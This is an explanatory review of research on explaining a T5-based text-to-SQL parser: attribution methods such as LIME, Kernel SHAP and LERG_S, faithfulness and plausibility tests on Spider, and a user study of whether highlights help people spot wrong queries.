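# Explaining language-model text-to-SQL parsers: the work of Ziyu Yao's group

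## What is a neural semantic parser, and why did this group want to explain one?

A semantic parser is a program that translates a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. When that expression is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, the task is called text-to-SQL. Most people who need data from a database cannot write SQL, and a parser lets them ask in ordinary English. Modern parsers are mostly neural networks that learn to translate from thousands of examples, and their output includes no explanation of how they arrived at one query rather than another.

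In the two-page paper *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers (Student Abstract)*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to supply such an account for one parser built on a language model. Daking Rai had joined Ziyu Yao's group at George Mason University in Virginia as a doctoral student in spring 2022, according to Yao's curriculum vitae (2024). Rai and Yao's coauthors, Yilun Zhou and Bailin Wang, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study followed several years of work by Yao on parsers that consult their users.

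### A question, a database and a query

*UnifiedSKG* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small database of concerts and singers as a sample input. The database has four tables, shown here with some of their columns.

| Table | Some of its columns |
|---|---|
| stadium | stadium_id, name, capacity |
| singer | singer_id, name, country, age |
| concert | concert_id, concert_name, stadium_id, year |
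| singer_in_concert | concert_id, singer_id |

The database's schema is the names and arrangement of its tables and columns. For the question "How many singers do we have?" the correct query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer`. This query closely matches the question, since "how many" corresponds to `COUNT` and "singers" to the `singer` table.

Other questions need more. "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" calls for names from one table and a count from another, so the query has to join the two tables on the column they share and then group the rows:

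```
SELECT stadium.name, COUNT(*)
FROM concert JOIN stadium ON concert.stadium_id = stadium.stadium_id
GROUP BY concert.stadium_id
```

Nobody asking that question would mention a join or an identifier column. Those parts of the query have to come from the schema.

A language model accepts only a sequence of text, so UnifiedSKG, the parser that Rai and colleagues explained, flattens everything into one line. The question comes first, then the name of the database, then each table with its columns. With most of the schema left out, the first example becomes:

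```
how many singers do we have? | concert_singer | stadium : stadium_id , ... | singer : singer_id , name , ... | ...
```

Software cuts this line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to T5, a language model from Google. T5 has two halves. The encoder turns the input into a list of vectors, one for each token, and each vector also carries information about the surrounding tokens. The decoder then writes the query from left to right. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and whatever it has already written. On text-to-SQL, UnifiedSKG simply takes the most probable token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole query *y* of *T* tokens, given the input *x*, is the product of the steps:

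p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Training on pairs of questions and queries raises the probability of the correct token at each step. It does not enforce the rules of SQL, so the decoder can output a column name that does not exist or leave a bracket open.

Earlier parsers ruled out many such errors by design. SQLNet, for instance, fills slots in a fixed sketch of a query: an aggregator such as COUNT, a column to return, then a column, an operator and a value for the WHERE condition. SyntaxSQLNet follows the syntax of SQL as a tree and calls a separate module for each part, as Yao, Su and colleagues (2019) describe in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*. These grammar-based designs restrict each decision to choices that make sense at that point. However, a slot-filling parser cannot produce a query that doesn't fit its sketch.

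### Spider and UnifiedSKG

Rai and colleagues studied a parser trained on Spider, a dataset that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and checking its 10,181 questions and their SQL queries over 200 databases, on subjects from colleges to television shows. Of these questions, 7,000 are for training, 1,034 for development (checking a model during research) and 2,147 for a final test. Yu and colleagues also added 1,659 training questions from six older datasets.

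In the standard setting, no database appears in more than one part of the dataset, so every development question involves a schema that was not in the parser's training data. Many earlier benchmarks used a single database and repeated the same queries in training and testing, so a model could score well by memorising templates. Spider also has four difficulty levels (easy, medium, hard and extra hard), based on how many SQL components a query contains. The stadium query above is medium.

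Spider's annotators avoided ambiguous questions, such as one about the "most popular" class when popularity could mean either ratings or enrolment. They also spelled out abbreviated column names, so "stu_id" became "student id". Both decisions make it more likely that a word in the question has an obvious counterpart in the schema. An explanation that links them will therefore look sensible more often on Spider than it might on a company's untidy database.

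UnifiedSKG puts 21 tasks involving tables, databases and other structured data into the same text-to-text form, including text-to-SQL on Spider. Yao and Wang were among its 23 authors, in minor roles. Both reviewed the manuscript, Wang advised on the experiments that trained one model on many tasks, and Yao suggested separating the earlier best results by whether a system had used extra pretraining. The 2023 study therefore partly examined a system that two of its own authors had helped with.

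The usual score on Spider is exact match, which compares a predicted query with the reference clause by clause and ignores the values in conditions. The scores below all come from the development set, whose databases don't appear in the training data. The last row refers to PICARD, a method by Scholak and colleagues that checks T5's output as it is generated and blocks continuations that would make the query invalid.

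| Parser | How it writes SQL | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain sequence model in the 2018 experiments | token by token | 4.1 |
| SQLNet in the 2018 experiments | slot-filling | 10.9 |
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | token by token | 58.1 |
| T5-large, 770 million parameters | token by token | 66.6 |
| T5-3B, 3 billion parameters | token by token | 71.8 |
| T5 with PICARD | token by token, with invalid continuations blocked | 75.5 |

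In 2018, plain sequence models mostly produced queries with grammatical errors, and slot-filling models did more than twice as well. Four years later, T5 far outperformed both, despite having no built-in knowledge of SQL's grammar. Xie and colleagues found that many of T5's errors on SQL were still invalid queries, though larger versions of the model produced fewer of them.

Rai and colleagues explained the smallest of these T5 models. They ruled out T5-3B because most of the methods they tried run the parser repeatedly on altered inputs, which would have taken too much computation. Their model's file name indicates that its input includes some of the database's cell values and that it uses prefix-tuning, which leaves T5 unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Xie and colleagues report 58.6 per cent accuracy for prefix-tuned T5-base on Spider, so the parser Rai and colleagues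 studied probably got about four queries in ten wrong.

The study's title uses "large language model" loosely. GPT-3, which Xie and colleagues also tried, has 175 billion parameters, roughly 800 times as many as T5-base. But larger models were not always more accurate. Codex, a model for code that they list at the same size as GPT-3, reached only about 43 per cent on Spider from a handful of examples in its prompt, well below the much smaller T5 that had been trained on the task.

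### Parsers that ask the user

Yao became interested in what a parser is doing because people's requests are often too vague to translate in one go. *Interactive Semantic Parsing for If-Then Recipes via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) deals with recipes, which are small programs that connect web services. Each recipe has a trigger channel, a trigger function, an action channel and an action function. One recipe's description, "record to evernote", names the note-taking service but not what to record or when. About 80 per cent of the descriptions in the standard test set were ambiguous or incomplete.

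Their system learned by trial and error when to ask for clarification. It gained a point for each correct component, lost a point for each wrong one, and received a smaller penalty for each question. For the Evernote request, it first asked which event should trigger the recipe. The reply, "If I like a tweet", also showed that the channel was Twitter, so the system didn't need to ask about that.

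MISP (model-based interactive semantic parsing) applied the idea to SQL. It wraps around an existing parser and checks the probability of each decision. When the probability falls below a set threshold, MISP asks the user a question in plain English and feeds the answer back into the parse. *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the correct query counts the entries under "School/Club Team" in rows where the player is Jalen Rose. The parser, a slot-filling model called SQLova, gets the first part right but then picks "School/Club Team" again as the column for the WHERE condition, which would make the query wrong whatever value followed. Its probability for that choice is low, so MISP asks the user, who picks "Player" instead. The parser then fills in the equals sign and the name.

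This works only if the parser's probability drops when the parser is wrong, and often it does not. Yao and colleagues observed in 2020 that neural parsers tend to be overconfident and that more training data does not fix this. When the parser assigns a high probability to a mistake, it asks no question, and the user gets a wrong answer without warning.

The user also has to understand the question and know the right answer. With simulated users, who always answer from the reference query, MISP raised SQLova's accuracy (the share of queries that return the right result) from 85 to 94 per cent on WikiSQL, an older dataset of simple queries over single tables. But on 100 sampled questions, the parser scored 89 per cent alone and 88 per cent with three human evaluators answering its questions. When the evaluators could see the table's contents and the reference query beforehand, accuracy rose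 to 93.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the set-up, in which evaluators had to guess the intent behind questions that other people had written. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how well real users would do with their own questions.

The 2020 work also retrained the parser on users' replies. Starting from a tenth of WikiSQL's training data, the parser reached 77.6 per cent exact match, against 79.4 for one with full expert annotation, while using less than a tenth of the annotations. The users were again simulated, and the gap to full annotation was much larger on the harder Spider queries. Yao and colleagues also explain why they did not simply ask users whether the final answer was correct. Someone who asks how many students have a grade average above 3.5 and gets "103" cannot tell whether that is right, because they don't already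 know the number.

This difficulty is also a reason to explain the parser's predictions. Users can learn from MISP's questions what the parser has chosen, one component at a time, but not which words in the request led to each choice. The questions give them no information about a query that the parser produces with high confidence. A local explanation, which covers a single prediction, could in principle show how the request led to the query, whether the parser's probability was high or low. In December 2022, a month after the conference accepted the two-page study, Yao also received a grant with the psychologist Tyler Shaw for work on algorithm explanation and human trust.

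### The puzzle and the two research questions

Rai and colleagues give a more theoretical reason for their study. Language models, which write SQL as a string of tokens from left to right, matched or beat parsers that build the query's structure explicitly, and nobody could clearly explain why. One would expect the structured parsers to have the advantage, because SQL clauses depend on one another and queries can sit inside other queries.

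They cite PICARD for this claim, but it is awkward evidence because it adds grammatical checks to T5's output and gains several points by doing so. Even without those checks, T5-3B comes close enough that the puzzle remains. Pretraining is an obvious possible explanation, since Google had trained T5 on a very large body of text before anyone trained it on Spider, and the plain sequence models of 2018 had no comparable preparation.

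Rai and colleagues ask two narrower questions. The first is which local explanation method is most faithful to the parser, meaning that it best reflects what the parser relied on. The second is how well the explanations agree with human intuition, a property called plausibility. The methods are forms of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to an output. In the singer example, they could show whether the table name in the query depended on the word "singers" in the question or on something else in the input. They could not show why T5 succeeds where the sequence models of 2018 failed, because that would require comparing parsers and the study covered only one.

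## How do attribution methods explain a generated SQL query, and which was most faithful?

Researchers first developed feature attribution for classifiers, which give one answer per input. A parser generates a whole query, so Rai and colleagues treated each query token as a separate prediction. To explain `singer` in `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer`, a program removes some words from the input, gives the decoder `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM` unchanged, and records the probability that `singer` comes next. It repeats this with other words removed, then calculates how much the probability depends on each word. Doing this for every query token produces a grid of scores, with one row per input token and one column per output token.

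One run of the parser on an altered input gives the probability of every token in the query, so a long query doesn't need more runs than a short one. However, fixing the start of the query can hide a word's influence. In the query that counts concerts for each stadium, the decoder has already written both table names and the column they share by the time it reaches `GROUP BY`. The word "each" might get a low score for `GROUP BY` even if it influenced the earlier tokens that made `GROUP BY` likely.

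### The six methods

Rai and colleagues compared six methods, five of which use the parser's probabilities on altered inputs. As a made-up example, suppose the parser has to write the column `capacity` for the question "How many seats does each stadium have?" The only words these methods remove from the question are "seats" and "stadium", and they leave everything else, including the schema, unchanged.

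| Words in the question | Probability of `capacity` |
|---|---|
| neither "seats" nor "stadium" | 0.05 |
| "stadium" only | 0.10 |
| "seats" only | 0.40 |
| both | 0.80 |

**LIME** fits a simple linear model to the parser's behaviour around one input. It runs the parser on altered versions of the input and finds the word scores that, added together, best predict the probability. Versions closer to the original get more weight. If all four rows of the table had equal weight, LIME would give "seats" 0.525 and "stadium" 0.225. If the row with neither word had almost no weight, the scores would approach 0.70 and 0.40, which are the drops in probability from deleting each word alone. LIME's scores therefore depend on the chosen rate at which weight falls with distance from the original.

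**The Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let p(S) be the probability of the output token when only the input tokens in the set S are present. With n input tokens, the score of token i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S ∪ {i}) − p(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average gain from adding token i when the tokens arrive in random order. "Seats" adds 0.35 if it arrives first and 0.70 if it arrives after "stadium", so its score is 0.525. "Stadium" adds 0.05 or 0.40, which gives 0.225. The two scores sum to 0.75, exactly the rise from 0.05 to 0.80.

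An exact calculation needs the probability for every possible set of tokens. An input of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰ such sets, so in practice programs sample them. **Kernel SHAP** fits a regression like LIME's, but weights the altered inputs so that the fitted scores approximate Shapley values. In the two-word example, it again gives 0.525 and 0.225.

The next two methods come from *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021), which adapted LIME and the Shapley value to models that write text. **LERG_L**, the LIME version, divides each probability of an output token by that token's probability on the full input, so that tokens with a high starting probability do not dominate the others. With equal weights, the scores in the example become about 0.66 and 0.28. For any one output token, the division rescales the scores without changing the order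 of the input words, but it matters when someone compares or adds up scores across the query.

**LERG_S** adapts the Shapley value by replacing probabilities with their logarithms:

Φᵢ = average over sampled sets S of [ log p(S ∪ {i}) − log p(S) ]

"Seats" multiplies the probability of `capacity` by eight whether or not "stadium" is present, so its score is ln 8, or about 2.08. "Stadium" always doubles the probability, so its score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

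**Attention** requires only a single run of the model on the unaltered input. At each step, T5's decoder takes weighted averages of the encoder's vectors, and the weights (called cross-attention) show how much each vector contributes. Every layer has several sets of these weights, and Rai and colleagues used the average of the last layer's sets as the explanation. The weights can't be negative, so they can't mark a word that makes the output less likely. A large weight at "seats" may also partly reflect the surrounding words, because the encoder's vectors contain overlapping information.

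### Necessity, sufficiency and the ranking

To compare the methods, Rai and colleagues used two tests that Tuan and colleagues had also introduced. Both use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a piece of text. For a query y of T tokens and an input x it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) )

A model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. The necessity test removes the top-scored words and divides the new perplexity by the original, so a higher result is better. The sufficiency test keeps only the top-scored words and measures the perplexity, so a lower result is better.

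In the example, removing "seats" cuts the probability of `capacity` from 0.80 to 0.10, which raises perplexity from 1.25 to 10 and gives a necessity of 8. Keeping "seats" without "stadium" leaves a probability of 0.40 and a perplexity of 2.5. An explanation that wrongly ranked "stadium" first would get a necessity of only 2 and a sufficiency of 10.

The tests use only the order of the scores, not their size. LIME, Kernel SHAP and LERG_S all put "seats" first here, so they would tie. Their orders can differ on longer inputs, or when a researcher has to merge the scores for many output tokens into one order for the whole query. Rai and colleagues do not describe how they merged them.

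On Spider, LERG_S did best on both tests, with Kernel SHAP close behind. The Shapley-based methods generally outperformed the rest, and attention did better than LIME and LERG_L. Rai and colleagues plot these results as curves for different percentages of the input removed or kept. Their text gives no values or significance tests, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell precisely how much they differ.

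This ranking partly matches what Tuan and colleagues had found for chatbots trained on everyday conversations. In their tests, LERG_S outperformed a simplified Shapley value by 12.8 per cent on necessity and 5.1 per cent on sufficiency, while LERG_L improved on LIME by only 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. They suspected that the regressions behind LIME and LERG_L had not reached their best solution. The same could easily happen with a text-to-SQL input, which is long because it contains the whole schema.

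Attention's result on SQL is more surprising. Tuan and colleagues also showed people the highest-scoring fifth of the words in a message and asked them to pick the right reply from four. People who saw the words with the highest attention chose correctly 35 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people who saw random words. The test measured how useful the words were to a reader, so it is only loosely comparable with the SQL result. A chat reply also often has no word-by-word match with the message before it, whereas "singers" and `singer` match almost exactly. Tuan and colleagues note that attention already detects such matches well, so Spider's tidy column names may have improved its result.

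### Can the ranking be trusted?

Some of LERG_S's lead could come simply from using the same logarithmic scale as the two perplexity tests, which come from the same paper. Suppose one word raises the probability of an output token from 0.001 to 0.1, and a second word raises the probability of another token from 0.5 to 0.9. The Shapley value scores the second word higher because it adds 0.4. LERG_S and the perplexity tests add up logarithms, so they give more weight to the first word, which multiplies the probability by 100.

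It probably doesn't account for the whole ranking. Kernel SHAP came close without being designed around log-probabilities, which suggests that averaging over many sets of words matters more than the choice of scale. LERG_S also came first in Tuan and colleagues' test with people, which did not use perplexity. It reached 56 per cent correct, against 54 for the simplified Shapley value and 46 for LIME.

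Yilun Zhou, who co-wrote the 2023 study, had earlier raised a more general problem in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). Zhou and Shah pointed out that a program can search directly for the order of words that scores best on a test of this kind. If the score really measures an explanation's quality, it is hard to see why anyone should use LIME or SHAP instead.

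They tried this on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their two measures resemble necessity and sufficiency but use the drop in the model's probability, averaged as words are removed or added one at a time. Subtracting one measure from the other gives a single score, where higher is better. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random order. It was also slightly faster than LIME.

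A search like this might exploit quirks of the measure without finding what the model relies on. To check for this, Zhou and Shah scored the same explanations on four other measures, and the explanations mostly did well. They also trained models on altered data in which known words determined the answer. In most cases, the search found those words about as reliably as the established methods did, although SHAP was more precise when the words were small substitutions, such as "the" for "a".

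Rai and colleagues did not run a direct search on UnifiedSKG, so LERG_S is the best of six candidates and may be well short of the best possible explanation. LIME also beat SHAP on Zhou and Shah's main score, while the Shapley-based methods beat LIME in the SQL study. These results don't contradict each other, because the model, the task and the exact formulas all differed, but they make it risky to assume that LERG_S would come first for another parser.

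Both tests also depend on inputs that no user would type. Keeping a fifth of UnifiedSKG's flattened line can split column names and delete the bars between tables, and the parser's training data from Spider contained nothing like that. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output on such fragments depends partly on chance factors, such as its random initial weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but these chance factors distort both the explanation and its score.

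To address this, Hase and colleagues included randomly stripped copies of the inputs in training. This lowered their text classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on stripped inputs. Scores for the explanations often got worse, which suggests that unnatural inputs had made good scores too easy to reach. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one scored better than LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, using the same amount of compute. Rai and colleagues report no such training for their parser.

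There is some evidence in favour of these tests. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) checked how often six measures gave a better score to an explanation from an established method than to random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of text classifier. The probability-based measures related to necessity and sufficiency did best, at about 76 and 74 per cent. Monotonicity did nearly as well but needed one run of the model for every word, while the top two needed five runs.

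That is a reasonable defence of using the tests to detect explanations unrelated to the model. It is a weaker defence of ranking LERG_S above Kernel SHAP, because distinguishing either method from random numbers is much easier than distinguishing the two from each other. Even in the easier comparison, the measures failed to favour the real explanation about a quarter of the time. Chan and colleagues also had to assume that the established methods were more faithful than chance, and they studied only classifiers. LERG_S was a defensible choice for the rest of the 2023 study, but its first place does not prove that its explanations are faithful.

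### Computing cost and interactions between words

Rai and colleagues named two technical limits in their work. The first was the amount of computing required, which had already ruled out T5-3B. The second was that all the methods score each token separately, so they miss interactions between tokens. For example, a question word and a column name may matter only as a pair.

To reduce computation, Rai and colleagues suggested improving the attention-based method. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) pursued the same idea for language models in general in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Simple averages of attention, like the one Rai and colleagues used, had proved unreliable, so they learned how much to rely on each set of attention weights from a sample of experiments that remove parts of the input. Their method performs about as well as approaches that need many removals for every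 explanation, and it takes much less computation.

Interactions between parts of an input are harder to find because there are so many possible combinations. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" separate credit for making the review positive, and misses the double negative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a method that finds such combinations in inputs of around 1,000 words or other parts, compared with about 20 for earlier methods.

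SPEX treats the model's output as a sum of contributions from sets of words and relies on almost all of those contributions being close to zero. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important set then leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, so SPEX can find it without trying every set. Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting sum predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings, and SPEX did up to 20 per cent better than methods that score single words. It can fail when many sets matter at once.

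For generated text, SPEX measures the output by log-perplexity, which affects what counts as an interaction. In the `capacity` example, "seats" alone adds 0.35 to the probability and "stadium" alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.75, so the words interact strongly on the probability scale. However, "seats" multiplies the probability by eight, "stadium" by two and both together by sixteen, so their effects add on the logarithmic scale and there is no interaction.

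SPEX also needs many runs, about 20,000 for an input with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to roughly a tenth with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of words matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Decision trees learn that kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains small trees to predict the language model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. If the trees predict the output poorly, the interactions may be wrong.

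Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP has done far worse than a plain linear regression on this measure of faithfulness, and sometimes worse than guessing the average output every time. The Shapley-based methods that led on Spider could therefore score poorly under a different definition of faithfulness. Shapley values are better suited to finding the few words that matter most than to predicting the output for any random masking.

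*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improved the tree-based approach again with ProxySHAP, which calculates Shapley interactions exactly for the trees and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, because with more parts it can add more noise than it removes. A Spider question with its schema usually has more than 30 tokens, so an explanation of a text-to-SQL parser would often have to rely on the trees alone.

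These methods make interactions feasible to compute, but they still mask words and so depend on unnatural inputs. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues tested their method on text-to-SQL. Both groups acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than a score for each word.

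## What did the explanations show, and did they help people spot wrong answers?

Rai and colleagues chose LERG_S, which scores each input token by its average effect on the log-probability of an output token, and then read samples of its explanations by hand. They called an explanation plausible if it agreed well with human intuition. They classed the others as partially plausible and found none completely implausible.

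### The plausibility ratings

| Explanations | Plausible (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 85 |
| Incorrect predictions | 70 |
| Easy, medium and hard questions | over 90 at each level |
| Extra-hard questions | 80 |
| Compositional attribution | 80 |
| Databases from the training data | 75 |
| New databases | 80 |

Compositional attribution means that each fragment of the query depends on the part of the question that expresses it. In the query that counts concerts for each stadium, `COUNT(*)` should depend on "how many" and `stadium.name` on "stadium". Rai and colleagues checked this only for correct predictions, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often the parser handles new combinations of familiar parts.

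Rai and colleagues randomly sampled only 20 correct and 20 incorrect predictions, so 85 and 70 per cent are 17 and 14 explanations. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 64 to 95 per cent and 48 to 85 per cent, respectively. If the true rates were equal, a gap of three or more explanations would still occur by chance about 45 per cent of the time.

The figures also give two different estimates of how many explanations are plausible on Spider's development set. The set has 868 questions at the three easier levels and 166 at the hardest, so the ratings by difficulty imply that at least 88 per cent are plausible. The sample from new databases, which make up the same set, gave 80 per cent. A difference of this size is unremarkable with 20 examples in a sample, but it is larger than some of the differences in the table.

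A bigger problem is that the paper reports no independent raters or measure of agreement between raters. Someone who sees the question and the query together already knows which words should matter, and "partially plausible" could describe almost any explanation that highlights one relevant word. Rai and colleagues did not include random highlights to check how often those would pass as plausible.

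Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, used a stricter procedure on another parser, SmBop. Two SQL experts marked the important words in 200 Spider questions, working from the question and the correct query. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program then compared their choices with the words that most affected SmBop's output. The six words with the most effect covered 49 per cent of the experts' words on average. Random choice would do about as well, since the questions averaged 12 words and six words picked at random from a 12-word question would cover half of the experts' words on average.

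Ning and colleagues found significantly more overlap when SmBop's query was correct than when it was wrong. Question length may explain part of that gap, because six words cover a smaller share of a long question, and long questions are probably harder to parse.

### Plausible explanations of wrong queries

Rai and colleagues give an example in which the parser chose a column called `hp` when it should have chosen `horsepower`. Since "hp" is the usual abbreviation for horsepower, the question might easily lead to either name. The parser can rely on the right words and still pick the wrong column. A feature attribution shows which words affected the choice, but a reader has to check separately whether the choice was right.

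The 2023 percentages suggest that a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct. A parser like this one is right about 59 per cent of the time. If 85 per cent of its correct predictions and 70 per cent of its incorrect ones have plausible explanations, then a prediction with a plausible explanation is right about 64 per cent of the time, about five percentage points above the parser's overall rate. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could be larger or zero.

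Attributions have been more revealing elsewhere. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about a single table by choosing a short sequence of operations, much like a SQL query. They used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty question x′, moves gradually to the real question x, and adds up the effect of each part of the input on the probability F along the way:

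IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here i is one component of the vectors that represent the words, and α runs from 0 (the empty question) to 1 (the real question). The scores add up to the total change in probability between the two questions.

Neural Programmer answered "which nation earned the most gold medals?" with an operation that takes the first row of the table. The word "gold" had a score of 0.98 for this operation and "most" had −0.62, so "most", the word that signals the largest number, made the model less likely to use that operation. The answer was correct only because the table already listed the countries in order. The model's accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent when Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered tables that exposed its reliance on row order.

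They also used the scores to predict what would make the model fail. Words such as "not" strongly influenced its choice of operations, so they added phrases like "in not a lot of words" to the questions. Putting that phrase at the end cut accuracy to 10 per cent. The model still answered only 3.3 per cent of questions correctly under all the versions of four such phrases. With phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "please answer", accuracy was 27.1 per cent even in combination. This is good evidence that the scores reflected the model's real behaviour.

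Neural Programmer may have been a worse parser than UnifiedSKG. Its developers trained it on final answers, so any sequence of operations that happened to reach the right answer counted as a success, whereas UnifiedSKG learned from SQL queries. But the two groups of researchers also looked for different things. Mudrakarta and colleagues looked for important words with low scores and then changed the questions to test their suspicions, while Rai and colleagues only judged whether the explanations made sense. UnifiedSKG could have similar weaknesses that reading its highlights would not reveal.

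### The 2024 user study

Mudrakarta and colleagues suggested showing users attributions, so that they could see which words a model had ignored and decide whether to trust its answer. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*. Yao and the psychologist Tyler Shaw were co-authors, and the National Science Foundation, George Mason University and Virginia's Commonwealth Cyber Initiative were among the funders.

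CCI contributed a grant that Yao and Shaw received in December 2022, which Yao lists at $60,000. CCI's project page, *Calibrating Trust in Human-Machine Interactions with Algorithm Transparency*, describes the hope that people who can see more of how an algorithm reaches its output will notice more of its mistakes, and will not lose all confidence in it when it makes one.

The participants were undergraduates without a programming background who took part for course credit. Of the 115 who signed up, 97 finished. Each practised on 10 questions from Spider and then judged 30 more. For every question, they could look at the database's tables and a few sample rows. They saw the result of the parser's query and an explanation, but not the SQL. They then decided whether the prediction was correct, and the website immediately told them whether they were right.

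Rai, Weiland and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of three levels of explanation:

- **Low:** a confidence score, which is the average probability of the tokens in the query.
- **Medium:** the confidence score, plus LERG_S highlights on the question. For "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'", the strongest highlights fell on "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO".
- **High:** the confidence score, plus a step-by-step account of the query in plain English. It showed the effect of the steps on the database, with confidence scores and highlights for individual steps.

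The parser was again a version of T5-base. Rai, Weiland and colleagues chose it partly because its mediocre performance would give them plenty of both right and wrong answers. It answered 17 of the 30 questions correctly.

| | Everyone (97) | Low (30) | Medium (32) | High (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the parser was right (%) | 70.16 | 68.82 | 68.56 | 72.77 |
| Accuracy when the parser was wrong (%) | 47.66 | 49.48 | 48.55 | 45.27 |
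| Total accuracy (%) | 60.41 | 60.44 | 59.89 | 60.85 |
| Average viewing time per question (seconds) | 24.28 | 17.22 | 18.04 | 36.05 |

Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 17 out of 30, or 56.67 per cent. The participants averaged 60.41 per cent, about one more question right. They accepted just over half of the wrong answers.

The three groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The low group accepted 69 per cent of the correct predictions and 51 per cent of the incorrect ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap was 17 points for the medium group and 18 for the high group. People who saw the most detailed explanations accepted more answers of both kinds and took twice as long.

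Comparing the low and medium groups tests LERG_S most directly, because the highlights were the only difference between them. The medium group scored about half a point lower than the low group. With around 30 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests the true benefit could still be as large as about four points, so the study doesn't rule out a small effect, though a large one looks unlikely.

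This is roughly what we would expect from the 2023 ratings. At the 2023 rates, a participant who accepted every answer with a plausible explanation and rejected every answer with a partially plausible one would have scored about 61 per cent on these 30 questions. The close match with the real scores may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the highlights gave even a careful reader little evidence for judging the answers.

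The confidence scores were not much help either. They were all above 95 per cent, and one participant remarked that the system "was 99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect". T5's overconfidence is one cause, but the formula made it worse by averaging the token probabilities. If the parser assigns a probability of 1 to 19 of a query's 20 tokens and 0.40 to the last, the average is still 0.97, although the probability of the whole query, which is the product, is 0.40. A single wrong column is enough to make a query wrong, so users need to know about doubt over a single token, which the average hides.

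The low group did best on easy and extra-hard questions, and the high group did best on medium and hard ones. The high group did much worse than the others on the extra-hard questions, but there were only three of these, so that result could easily depend on the particular examples.

### The case for the medium level

Rai, Weiland and colleagues nevertheless favour the medium level, mainly because the medium group was the only one whose accuracy rose during the study. Its members also spent longer on each question as they went on, while the other two groups sped up and became less accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that people were learning to use the highlights, and that the other explanations either had too little detail or were too complicated to hold their attention.

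That is possible, and it would matter in practice, because people who use a parser at work see far more than 30 queries. But the evidence is a straight line fitted to 30 points for each group, and the paper gives no slopes or significance tests for these lines. The three groups had nearly the same average, so if accuracy rose in the medium group and fell in the others, the medium group must have started out behind. The highlights may have confused people at first and helped them later, or the lines may reflect noise. A longer study could show which explanation is right.

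In the medium and high groups, judgements that took longer were more often correct. Rai, Weiland and colleagues regard this as evidence that the explanations work when people take the time to understand them. But participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more conscientious, and may have spent the extra time studying the database rather than the explanations.

Rai, Weiland and colleagues also favour the medium level because trust fell least in that group. Participants in all three groups filled in a standard 12-item questionnaire before and after the study, with items such as "I am wary of the system", and trust fell in every group. However, they had just learned that the parser was wrong on 13 of 30 questions, often with a confidence score close to 100 per cent. One person in the medium group wrote that the AI was "often wrong but still convincing, which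 is concerning". Losing some trust was sensible, so the smallest drop is not necessarily the best outcome.

The study also had no group without explanations. Everyone saw at least a confidence score, so the results cannot show whether any of the explanations were better than none. The 56.67 per cent from accepting every answer is a useful baseline, but it doesn't replace such a group. People who saw only the question, the database and the answer might have done just as well as those given explanations, by checking the answer against the sample rows.

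### Other studies of people checking AI

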